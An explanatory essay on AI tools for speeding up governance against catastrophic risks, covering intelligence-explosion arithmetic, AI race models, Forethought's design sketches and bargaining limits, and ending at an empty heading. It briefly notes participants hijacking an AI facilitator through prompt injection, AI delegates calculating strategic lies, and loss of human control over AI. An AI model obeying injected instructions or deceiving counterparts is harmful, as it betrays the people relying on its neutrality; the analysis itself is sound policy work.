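# Using AI to speed up governance and coordination against catastrophic risks, and the risk of entrenching power

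## Fast-moving risks and slow institutions

Several research groups propose using artificial intelligence (AI) to help governments, companies and the public spot catastrophic risks early, reach agreements about them and check that everyone keeps to the agreements. Catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an engineered pathogen that spreads faster and kills more often than any natural one, or a lasting loss of human control over very capable AI systems. The main argument for the proposals is that technology may soon move too fast for parliaments, regulators and treaty conferences, which work at human speed, to respond before the damage happens. Critics, and quite a few proponents, worry that the same tools would help whoever already holds power and might make that power permanent.

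An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. A programmer might tell one to repair a faulty program, and it will read the code, run tests, change files and try again until the tests pass or it gives up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Definitions vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the main source for the timing argument, requires performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its definition leaves out cost, but cost still matters to its argument, which depends on running enormous numbers of AI researchers.

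### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. About three months would separate the launch of the Manhattan Project from Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. If every process sped up by the same factor, history would run the same course. But faster research would not make people think ten times faster, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be one reason its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. They suggest that a closer picture of the problem is a century at normal speed in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

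They think a decade like this is more likely than not once AI reaches parity with human researchers, meaning that AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work research requires. The decade would start soon after that point, not in 2025. They expect parity within two decades and think it could come well within one.

The paper's headline figure, that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort, comes from combining several growth rates. When it was written, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. The hardware available for running finished models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying ten by 2.5 gives 25-fold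 annual growth in AI research effort, an increase of 2,400 percent, compared with 4 percent for human researchers.

How much extra effort would a century of progress in ten years take? They borrow an equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, $A$; $S$ is the number of effective researchers and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. $\beta$, which they set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as knowledge accumulates. With 4 percent more researchers each year, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast for a decade, research effort has to rise roughly 600-fold.

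The paper's conservative scenario provides far more than that. Even if training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (One sentence in the paper gives ten billion, but the paper's table and the arithmetic both give ten million.) In the equation, this increase produces more than three hundred years of progress.

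The argument is weakest on physical work. Drug trials take time, experiments often have to follow one another, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a wide margin. They add that simulation could replace some experiments, and that fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slower fields. But the margin depends heavily on the form of the equation. In a footnote, they try a version in which useful parallel work runs out, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The ten million-fold increase then yields growth of 19.6 percent a year, against the roughly 15 percent needed for the century's progress, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case then "no longer seems clear". A reader who doubts that more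 thinking can make up for slow physical work has good reason to doubt the full tenfold speed-up, though not necessarily a smaller one.

Progress could be faster if AI automates AI research, because better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this loop roughly even odds of accelerating. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues frame the question in terms of $r$, the returns to research effort. Once research is fully automated, each round of improvement comes faster than the last if $r$ is above 1, and progress fades if it is below 1. The paper, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 and stresses that they rest on very little data. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop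 the loop. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the sceptic's reply that no system has ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. That counts against the loop more than against the conservative scenario, which doesn't depend on it. Both still require parity, which nobody has observed either.

### How fast AI is moving

One estimate of AI progress used in the argument has risen since 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023.

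AI time horizons should be interpreted with care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. A steady doubling of the time horizon therefore doesn't mean that task difficulty rises at a steady rate. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks are too tidy, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter stretches of real work than the benchmarks imply. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test from METR's November update in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models learn fastest where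 a computer can check the answer. If that pattern lasts, AI may speed up work in code and mathematics well before it can offer the kind of judgment that a cabinet or a regulator needs.

There is also some direct evidence on the loop. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found the company's benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers use mainly as an assistant. Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), adds that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. The finding makes it harder to treat the loop as pure speculation,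 though a near doubling with people still in charge is far short of an intelligence explosion.

### Many decisions at once

Faster research would bring forward new weapons, new means of surveillance, disputes over resources in space and questions about the legal standing of AI systems, all within a few terms of office. The pressure on institutions would vary by risk. Chan and colleagues note that attack and defence might both move at AI speed in computer security, but a biological virus copies itself while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

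MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems, such as the search for new drugs, can be left to the more capable AI that will exist by then, but others cannot. An attempt to seize power could succeed using AI of middling ability, and its leaders would then control whatever came later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and some bargains are available only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share of the future to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

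### Why rivals who prefer caution may race

The other obvious answer is to slow down, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast assumes a default path with no collective agreement to do so. But a company that slows down alone can end up worse off. Suppose two companies would both like to spend another year on safety tests. If only one waits, it loses the market and still faces the danger its rival creates. If neither waits, they share the market and the danger is greater. Each may conclude that hurrying is better whatever the other does, and both end up with less safety than they wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem.

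Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the idea formally in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety lowers a team's score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team that reduces safety improves its odds of winning and gives the others a reason to reduce theirs.

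*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI laboratories in which arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them hoped to gain, but each takes into account only part of the hazard that its own speed adds. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research extends this to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

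These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the model's sensitivity to competition until racing laboratories chose that speed. In the model, delay helps only because safety research keeps accumulating in the meantime. Without that research, slower development only lengthens the exposure to dangerous systems.

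People do behave somewhat as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. A regulator can impose the common rule within one country, but no such authority exists between countries, which is why *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats a race between states as much harder to contain. Rival states would have to negotiate the rule themselves and find a way to check that the other side obeys it.

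### Help for institutions, and for those who run them

The first of two claims to test against the evidence is that AI can help institutions keep up with fast-moving risks. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by the research organisation Forethought, recommends building forecasting aids and automated negotiators before the dangers they would address arrive. Even a small head start could matter if it means a protective capability comes before a dangerous one. Anyone can build such a tool without permission from rivals, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need everyone's consent.

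The second claim is that the same help can entrench whoever controls it. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can desert him. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this restraint disappears if machines that obey him do the work. Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that checks between branches of government, companies and states hold only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. They also recommend bringing AI into policy work, so they clearly see the two claims as compatible. A ministry that can draft, negotiate and enforce a measure in a day may contain an epidemic, but it may also enforce a measure before a court or an opposition party has read the text.

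Discussions of this danger often conflate three outcomes that differ greatly in severity. Power concentration is a shift of decision-making power to fewer people at the expense of the rest, as when a council loses its vote and the mayor decides alone, though the town may still vote the mayor out. Entrenchment is a change that makes those in power harder to remove or constrain, as with a ruler whom nobody can remove because his police are machines that obey only him. He will still die, and his successor may govern differently. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, such as the adoption of a rule that nobody can ever change because automated systems enforce it and no one can alter them. Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two nations that set up machines to enforce a treaty indefinitely and are bound by it long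 after both regret it. So a finding that AI moved influence from a parliament to a ministry would be evidence of concentration, but would not show whether anyone could reverse it.

### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Much of the material on AI and institutions has to be read with this dilemma in mind, because very little of it is conclusive and different kinds of material support quite different conclusions.

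A design proposal, such as Forethought's, can show that a tool is conceivable and what it would have to do, but not whether it would work or whether anyone would adopt it. Formal theory establishes what follows from its assumptions, though its conclusions may not hold for actual companies and states if they differ from the players in the model. Macrostrategy, the attempt to reason about the long-run course of civilisation from trends and analogies, can identify a danger worth preparing for and show which assumptions the argument most depends on, but the probabilities it gives are still the personal judgments of the people who wrote it.

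Experiments can establish cause and effect for the people and tasks they cover, but it is uncertain how well the results generalize, since participants in a laboratory race don't risk losing a company or a country. Deployed systems show what officials actually do with AI, although governments tend to begin with easy cases and seldom keep a comparison group. Historical cases involve real stakes and real institutions, but there are few of them, none involved AGI, and nobody can rerun a crisis to see what a faster government would have done.

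## What AI-assisted institutions would do

An AI-assisted institution is a body that uses AI to help make, negotiate or check collective decisions. The most detailed plans for such bodies are in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). Forethought published these designs without first building prototypes. It calls them "just early sketches" and expects some of the eventual tools to look quite different.

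### Building the remedy first

In an earlier Forethought paper (March 2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt divide useful AI tools into three clusters. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people see what is coming and decide what to believe. This cluster also includes AI that helps with philosophy, because a society could make a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing. Coordination tools help groups reach and keep agreements that would benefit all of them. Risk-targeted tools address a specific danger, for example by detecting attempts to synthesise a pandemic virus or by automating AI safety research.

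Companies would build many of these tools anyway. According to the paper, nobody is likely to speed up an important tool by decades, and the most obviously profitable ones might arrive only weeks or months sooner. But it argues that a small speedup can change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose that a model able to design a dangerous virus will appear in June, and a system that recognises such designs in August. For two months, an attacker could design a virus that no system would recognise. Finishing the recognition system ten weeks sooner would close that gap, although ten weeks would hardly matter in a slower field.

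This depends on the tool being in use by June. A screening system protects nobody until the firms that make DNA to order have installed it. The argument is also strongest when the danger and the remedy would have arrived close together, which is hard to know in advance. If the remedy would have been a year late, getting it ten weeks sooner would shorten the dangerous period but not eliminate it. Money spent on a helpful application may also speed up AI in general, a concern the paper discusses in an appendix.

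The paper gives four ways to speed up the development and adoption of a chosen tool, such as an automated negotiator. A developer could collect good training data and build a test that grades negotiated deals automatically. Engineers could write scaffolding, which is software that feeds documents to an existing model and takes it through a task in steps. The next model may make the scaffolding obsolete, but the effort is still worthwhile if the tool works during a critical few months. Advocates could persuade AI companies or governments to devote computing power to negotiation. Computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research. Finally, the negotiator may need improvements that have little to do with AI, such as a better interface, stronger privacy protection or a foreign ministry that is ready to use it.

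Forethought suggests that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and that more than half might do so later. It argues that a few people could direct a great deal of machine labour, that few have tried, and that they can work in parallel instead of competing for a few political levers. The 30 percent does not come from a calculation, so it mainly reflects how strongly the two authors hold the view. They also warn that coordination tools could help a clique take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats.

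### Group decisions

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes particular tools in more detail, including automated negotiators and systems for confidentially verifying agreements. "Defense-favoured" means that Forethought wants to speed up only the versions that aid protection more than abuse, though it says it isn't yet confident which those are.

The tool it considers closest to feasible is a facilitator for groups of 3 to 300 people. For example, forty officials might have to decide whether to close airports during an outbreak. The organiser describes the decision and supplies written background. The system then interviews each official privately, whenever that person is free, and maps the considerations and who agrees about what. It researches points of fact and works out who is most likely to know something that would change the group's understanding.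 After checking a summary with the key people, it proposes a statement or a next step. The officials approve or object, and the system revises the proposal until it has the broadest support it can get. They end up with a proposal and a list of issues they still have to resolve. The process saves time mostly because the system can hold all forty conversations at once.

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from 2024, already does a version of this. The harder technical problem is to map a discussion accurately while people are still changing their minds. Participants could also abuse the system by lying to it or by hiding instructions in their submissions to hijack the model (prompt injection). Forethought suggests that transparency may be enough, because others could then look for cheating. But private interviews are valuable partly because a junior official can safely say that the minister's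 plan will fail. The facilitator would lose that benefit if it published everything, though publishing nothing would make lying easier. The sketch's partial solution is a separate service that confirms a confidential claim without revealing it.

### Disputes

Some agreements never happen because a dispute over them would cost too much to settle. Two AI companies might want to exchange the results of safety tests, for example, but each expects the other to hold something back and neither wants years of litigation. Forethought's proposed automated arbitrator would read their contract when they sign it, flag unclear terms and have both sides confirm its interpretation. If one side later complained, the system would gather documents, transaction records and messages, interview both parties and invite more evidence. It would then assess the case under legal precedent and ordinary morality, and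 from each party's point of view, simulate a debate if reasonable views conflict, and decide what is fairest.

The parties would receive a ruling with detailed reasons. If a third party was holding their money in escrow until the outcome was clear, the ruling could release it automatically. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for a review by human auditors, and could ultimately go to court.

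Current models can already do basic versions of most of this. They are much worse at deciding what happened in the physical world when the digital evidence conflicts, and nobody can yet prove that such a system is neutral. Among possible abuses, the sketch focuses most on fabricated evidence, for which it proposes a small extra penalty. More generally, it warns that tools that need a lot of computing power may favour the rich. One reader of the sketches pointed out that systems built on the same underlying model would share its blind spots. This seems especially serious for appeals, because a second automated review could repeat the first one's mistake, leaving only the more expensive human review to catch it.

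AI arbitration is straightforward to test. A firm could give the AI every document in its ordinary cases, keep the human rulings binding, and compare the AI's rulings with them. Regular disagreement in one direction would be a strong warning, though agreement wouldn't prove that the AI was right.

### Finding the right people

People can't make an agreement if they never meet. A virologist in Brazil and a customs analyst in Kenya might each hold half the evidence of a smuggling route without knowing the other exists. AI matchmaking running in the background would find such pairs before either person went looking.

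A user could state a wish directly, or let the system read their social media posts, emails, searches and conversations with chatbots. The system would use this information to write a private profile of what the person wants and can offer, and would ask about the points it is least sure of. A registry would hold partly concealed versions of the profiles. Software acting for each user would search the registry and reveal just enough about a possible match to show whether it is worth pursuing. It would then notify the user or take the first steps towards an introduction.

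Forethought thinks that current AI could do most of this, and that people would pay for it. The main difficulty is privacy. If many people can inspect the registry, companies and states could use its record of what everyone wants for surveillance or harassment, but a registry that nobody can inspect helps criminals find accomplices. Forethought suggests filtering who sees which data, but says it doesn't know how best to solve the problem. It expects someone to build the tool regardless.

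According to a footnote, small cliques with clear interests already find one another fairly easily, which is one reason tyrants have tried to limit other people's networks. By this reasoning, matchmaking would help scattered citizens most, but only if tyrants can't reach the registry.

### Checking what institutions say

Structured transparency means letting a checker learn an agreed fact without seeing the confidential data behind it. Forethought applies the idea to government and illustrates the harm of poor oversight with the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions.

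In the simpler version, a watchdog that already has a right to an institution's records uses AI to read more of them. In the more ambitious version, the institution continually deposits its records in a sealed computing environment that no person can browse. An AI system there compares the institution's press releases, budgets and regulatory filings with the internal records, looking for contradictions and for decisions that broke normal procedure. It investigates possible problems and passes the serious ones to human reviewers. The watchdog, and perhaps the public, receives the findings while the records stay sealed.

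The software has to be extremely accurate, because honest records vastly outnumber those that show wrongdoing. If ten records in a million show wrongdoing, a system that catches all ten and wrongly flags one innocent record in a thousand still produces about a thousand false alarms, so roughly 99 percent of its flags are wrong. Further automated checks would remove many of these false alarms. Detecting records that an institution doctored before depositing them is harder, and the institution may use AI to doctor them.

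Forethought also warns that someone could use the system to leak confidential data, or to ruin a department whose error rate is normal. To address false accusations, it would give the accused a right to respond with more data. Institutions may resist the arrangement, and the ambitious version would probably need new laws. Forethought therefore proposes starting with old cases whose internal documents are now public, such as the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Another early trial would help a US inspector general, who already has legal access, check whether agencies had good grounds for withholding documents.

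### Looking for weak points in rules

"Charter tech" is Forethought's name for tools that analyse rules before they take effect. The user supplies a constitution, company charter, treaty or voting procedure. The software turns it into a diagram of who holds which role, what each person may do, how many votes a decision needs, and who can audit or appeal. It marks ambiguous wording and searches for familiar weaknesses, such as a chair who controls the agenda. It can also run simulations in which some participants try to cheat. The user gets a forecast of how the rules are likely to work, a list of ways to abuse them, and safer wording that preserves the original purpose.

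Suppose a draft law lets an agency extend its emergency powers by thirty days unless the legislature objects. The software might flag that the legislature is in recess for six weeks every summer, so the agency could extend its powers then, with nobody there to object. The software could suggest that the powers lapse unless the legislature votes to keep them.

Finding a loophole in the text is probably easier than predicting whether anyone will use it, because that depends on ambition, custom and fear of disgrace as much as on wording. The sketch proposes testing the forecasts on groups that change their rules often, such as open-source software projects. Success there would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to governments, which control armies.

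A would-be autocrat could use the same analysis to find weaknesses to exploit. Forethought warns of corporate capture and coups, but thinks the tool could still be very beneficial if everyone has access to it. Equal access may not be enough, because it favours whoever can act on the analysis faster. In the example, closing the loophole takes a vote of the legislature, while the head of the agency can exploit it alone.

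### Seeing what is coming

These designs all depend on someone having noticed a problem. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) adds three tools for strategic awareness. One would answer questions about the future much as a search engine answers questions about the present. A user might ask whether a country's AI industry will do well, and the software would turn this into questions with checkable answers, look at how often similar things have happened, search for current evidence and return probabilities with an explanation. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but these systems often fail to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, and past frequencies offer little help with some of the most important questions.

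A second tool would run a scenario hundreds of times and report the common outcomes and turning points. AIs would play the governments and companies, and another AI would act as game master, deciding what their choices lead to. The runs would not be independent evidence, because any bias in the game master's judgments would affect them all. A scenario about 2030 also couldn't be checked against events until then. *Deep Future*'s builder gives the example of an imagined user of this prototype scenario planner who reads a news story about rare-earth minerals and gets several days' worth of strategic analysis in 15 minutes. The example describes the intended use rather than a timed trial, and it doesn't show whether the analysis would be right.

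The third tool would automate open-source intelligence, which uses public records to piece together what governments and companies are doing. A reader could click on a news story and see the likely motives behind it, with evidence for each. Forethought expects this to do more good than harm but is not confident, because actors with private information would keep their advantage and have more reason to reveal it selectively. All three tools could help people scheme. If more computing power keeps producing better foresight, they would also help the rich outmanoeuvre everyone else.

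### The adoption gap

Most of these tools could be useful to a government, but only if it can buy and run them. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government is falling behind private firms in adopting AI and will probably fall further behind. The paper reports that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, although the figures in a footnote, 2 percent of private listings in 2023 and about 0.25 percent of public ones, imply eight times. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would regulate AI or respond to an epidemic.

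Some of the other evidence is weaker. In a survey by Amazon's cloud business, 12 percent of public-sector technology managers said their organisation had adopted generative AI, while a national survey found that 28 percent of adults used it for work. Comparing the two figures is of limited use because the first counts organisations and the second counts people. The number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that adoption was growing.

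Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because its causes are old and persistent. Agencies have few technical staff, ageing computers, scattered data and slow purchasing rules, and an official who tries something new risks blame if it fails and gains little if it works. Firms that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use it better. Faster progress also widens the gap in absolute terms. If the best system's capability goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, an agency that is always one step behind trails by 1, then 2, then 4, then 8. The agency still has half the leader's capability at each step, so how much this matters depends on whether its job requires a fixed share of the leader's capability or keeping up in absolute terms. Vaintrob says the gap could stop widening if AI progress plateaus, adoption becomes a national priority, or government takes more direct control of AI development.

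The gap matters partly because a regulator that can't follow what AI companies are doing has to rely on what they tell it. The gap could also shift power inside government without anyone planning it, since an agency that uses AI well can handle more work and gradually takes on other agencies' responsibilities.

Vaintrob describes two bad outcomes. In the first, state capacity collapses, leaving the federal government largely ineffective and easy to exploit. Vaintrob suggests preparing for this with independent auditors who could stand in for the government, institutions in other countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and safety agreements made directly with AI companies. In the second, the government neglects AI until a crisis or a sudden change of priorities, then rushes to install powerful systems with little testing. By then there may be fewer suppliers, each with more bargaining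 power. For this case, Vaintrob proposes teams of experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, tools that others have tested in advance, and plans for using them. Gradual adoption now would make both outcomes less likely, though it could also lead officials to want more automation than they can manage safely.

One reader who commented on the paper objected to the remedy, arguing that a government that depends on AI will be reluctant to restrict it, just as it would find it hard to ban Microsoft Office if the software turned out to be dangerous. The reader also thought that a lack of will, not of competence, was holding back good AI regulation. The reply is that a government needs both, and that one with no expertise of its own will depend even more on its suppliers. This is a persuasive case for hiring engineers and keeping several suppliers, but a less persuasive one for putting AI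 into daily work that would stop if a regulator switched the system off.

Another reader doubted that outsiders could prepare for a rushed adoption. Even in an emergency, the government would have to approve a tool at several levels, buy it and train staff to use it, which may take as long as building its own. AI could draft much of the paperwork, as another comment proposed, but an official would still have to sign it. This objection is strong against a tool that stays outside government until a crisis, but much weaker against one that an agency has already bought and practiced using.

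### A hypothetical: five governments and 72 hours

The following case and its hours are invented. A developer discovers that its new model can guide an amateur through an attack on power grid control systems. The developer also learns that another company will release a model with the same ability in 72 hours. Five governments need to decide together whether to demand a delay and what to tell their electricity companies. Each step has to wait for the one before it.

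| Step | Hours without the tools | Hours with them | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer confirms the result and discloses it | 14 | 10 | The chief executive and lawyers must agree to share a trade secret |
| Governments verify the danger | 24 | 12 | Officials with security clearance must see the model work |
| Agencies find and brief the right experts | 16 | 2 | Experts have to read the briefing |
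| The five governments compare positions | 24 | 4 | Officials have to answer the facilitator's questions |
| Lawyers prepare a common text | 20 | 3 | A lawyer in each country checks it |
| Ministers authorise it | 30 | 30 | Ministers, and in one country a parliamentary committee, must meet |
| Total | 128 | 61 | |

Matchmaking software finds the grid engineers, and forecasting software helps estimate how soon attacks might follow a release. The AI facilitator interviews officials in five time zones at once, and the interviews show that they agree on the delay but disagree about warning the public. Charter software checks which emergency law each country can use. With these tools, the process finishes 11 hours early instead of more than two days late.

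Even if briefing, comparing positions and drafting took no time, the governments would save only another nine hours. If one of the five has never approved the tools for secret material, its staff have to do those three steps by hand. That takes 60 hours instead of nine and pushes the joint decision to 112 hours. The other four governments can wait for the fifth and miss the deadline, or go ahead without it.

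Distrust of the models could also use up the margin. In a discussion of Forethought's tools, one reader said a major crux was whether people trust the models not to be subtly biased. A minister who doesn't trust them will ask staff to redo the summary, and 11 hours leaves little time for that.

The largest remaining saving would come from shortening the 30 hours that ministers need. A law could let one official in each country order a week's delay without waiting for a cabinet or a committee, and the five governments would then finish in little more than a day. But charter software ought to flag a clause that gives one official that power.

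## What bargaining theory says about AI mediators

In the 72-hour example, five governments wanted much the same thing and answered the facilitator's questions honestly. But an AI mediator, meaning an AI system that acts as a go-between and proposes terms to the parties, will often deal with people who gain by misleading it. Economists and political scientists have worked out in some detail what any mediator can achieve in that situation.

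### Why useful deals fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to find it. Part of his answer was private information. Each government knows more than its enemy about its own army and its willingness to fight, and can get better terms by exaggerating both. He also argued that a rising country may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep its word once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight now. This can happen even if neither side has secrets.

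Agreement is also harder to reach when many parties must consent. Suppose a factory can expand only if all 100 of its neighbours agree, and each has a 99 percent chance of finding the terms acceptable. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 100 will agree is only 37 percent. Any neighbour who realises that the project needs their signature can also hold out for most of the profit.

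### Delegates, sealed mediators and auditors

In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that speaks or acts for it. The delegates talk through a neutral mediation system. They return to the people they represent with a proposal, or sooner if something comes up that only a person should decide.

Suppose two AI laboratories are discussing a pause in training larger models. Laboratory A would accept a six-month pause if B paused too, but if A admits this and the talks fail, B has learned something useful about a competitor. A more secure design would have both laboratories send encrypted positions to an AI model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into and that can prove which program it is running. The model would return either terms that both could accept or a finding that no deal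 exists, then erase the positions.

This makes failure less harmful, because an unsuccessful negotiation no longer exposes either side's limits. It also helps when there are many parties, since software can compare hundreds of positions at once. But it doesn't make anyone keep the deal, so Forethought proposes confidential monitoring. The two laboratories would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether A has trained a model above the agreed size. The auditor would read all of A's records, ask for anything that seemed missing, send the same report to both laboratories and delete the data. B could then rely more on A's promise, provided that B could do something about a breach. Forethought thinks people can already experiment with automated negotiation when little is at stake, but expects that an auditor would have to be very reliable to be useful.

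Software can sometimes make a promise believable because others can read its code. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. In the race described earlier, where each company does better by hurrying whatever the other does, each could submit a program that waits if the other program is identical and hurries otherwise. Both then wait, and neither gains by switching to another program. This works only if the program controls what the company does. Otherwise, a company could submit a cooperative program and still train its model on computers outside the program's control.

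### The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

None of this gives a party a reason to state its true position to the mediator. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that this problem can prevent worthwhile trades. Their model has one seller, one buyer and one item, and each side privately knows what the item is worth to them. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Both care only about their expected gain, either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the item changes hands every time the buyer values it more than the seller does.

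In the standard example, the buyer's value $v$ and the seller's cost $c$ are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade is worthwhile half the time. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain, counting the occasions with no trade as zero, would be

$$\int_0^1\int_0^v (v-c)\,dc\,dv=\frac{1}{6}$$

A buyer who values the item at 0.8 could claim to value it at 0.6 to try to pay less, so the mediator has to leave high-value buyers enough profit to make lying unattractive. It has to do the same for low-cost sellers, who could overstate their costs. In this example, the most a mediator can collect from buyers averages $2v-1$ over the completed trades, and the least it can pay sellers averages $2c$. It can break even only if $2(v-c)-1$ averages at least zero, which means completed trades must produce an average gain of at least 1/2.

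If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the average gain per trade is only 1/3. The mediator has to give up the least valuable trades until the average reaches 1/2, and this happens when it allows a trade only if value exceeds cost by at least 1/4. Writing $g$ for the gain, which has density $1-g$, the total that remains is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg=\frac{9}{64}$$

or about 84 percent of 1/6. Most of the value survives, but almost 44 percent of the worthwhile trades don't, because the lost trades are the small ones.

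A simple procedure already does this well. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the good at $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v+\tfrac{1}{12}$, and a seller whose cost is $c$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac{1}{4}$. A buyer with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.62, while a seller with a cost of 0.6 asks for 0.65. They don't trade, although any price between 0.6 and 0.8 would have left both better off.

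A faster mediator is still subject to the limit, because even with a million rounds of offers a second, the buyer would have a reason to understate what the item is worth to them. Sealed hardware doesn't remove the limit either. It prevents the other side from reading a party's position, but it doesn't give the party a reason to report that position truthfully.

The theorem assumes that the mediator can't verify private facts. A mediator that can check both the buyer's value and the seller's cost can arrange every worthwhile trade and split the gain. If it can check only the seller's cost, perhaps from the seller's accounts, it can still arrange every worthwhile trade by setting the price equal to that cost. But the seller then earns nothing, and any higher price would lose some trades. Sellers therefore have good reason not to share their accounts unless buyers also disclose their private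 information or pay something in advance. Some private facts also aren't recorded anywhere. An auditor may be able to count a country's chips but not check how much its government would sacrifice to keep them.

Forethought's sketches concede that lying to a mediator will sometimes benefit a party, and propose looking for a setup in which it rarely does or in which parties can't easily tell when it would. One reader objected that if some loss is unavoidable, the designer might as well choose the procedure that makes honesty the best policy and accept the loss. One reply was that the theorems assume perfectly rational players, so people might behave less exploitatively if the best lie were too hard to calculate. Another suggested reputation, repeated dealings, and including more parties and issues. The reader had already allowed that something like a credit score, which carries information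 from one deal to the next, might reduce the total loss, though the theorem would still apply to the larger game. Someone also mentioned claims that the losses are small in practice. The reader skimmed a paper on this and found that it assumed only a few possible valuations, whereas real bargainers can have any number.

The reader is right if the parties are fully rational. If a procedure achieves some outcome when everyone lies as cleverly as possible, another procedure can achieve the same outcome when everyone tells the truth. The hope that good lies will be too hard to calculate is also weakest when AI delegates bargain, because calculating them is the sort of work a party would give its delegate.

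### Who gains

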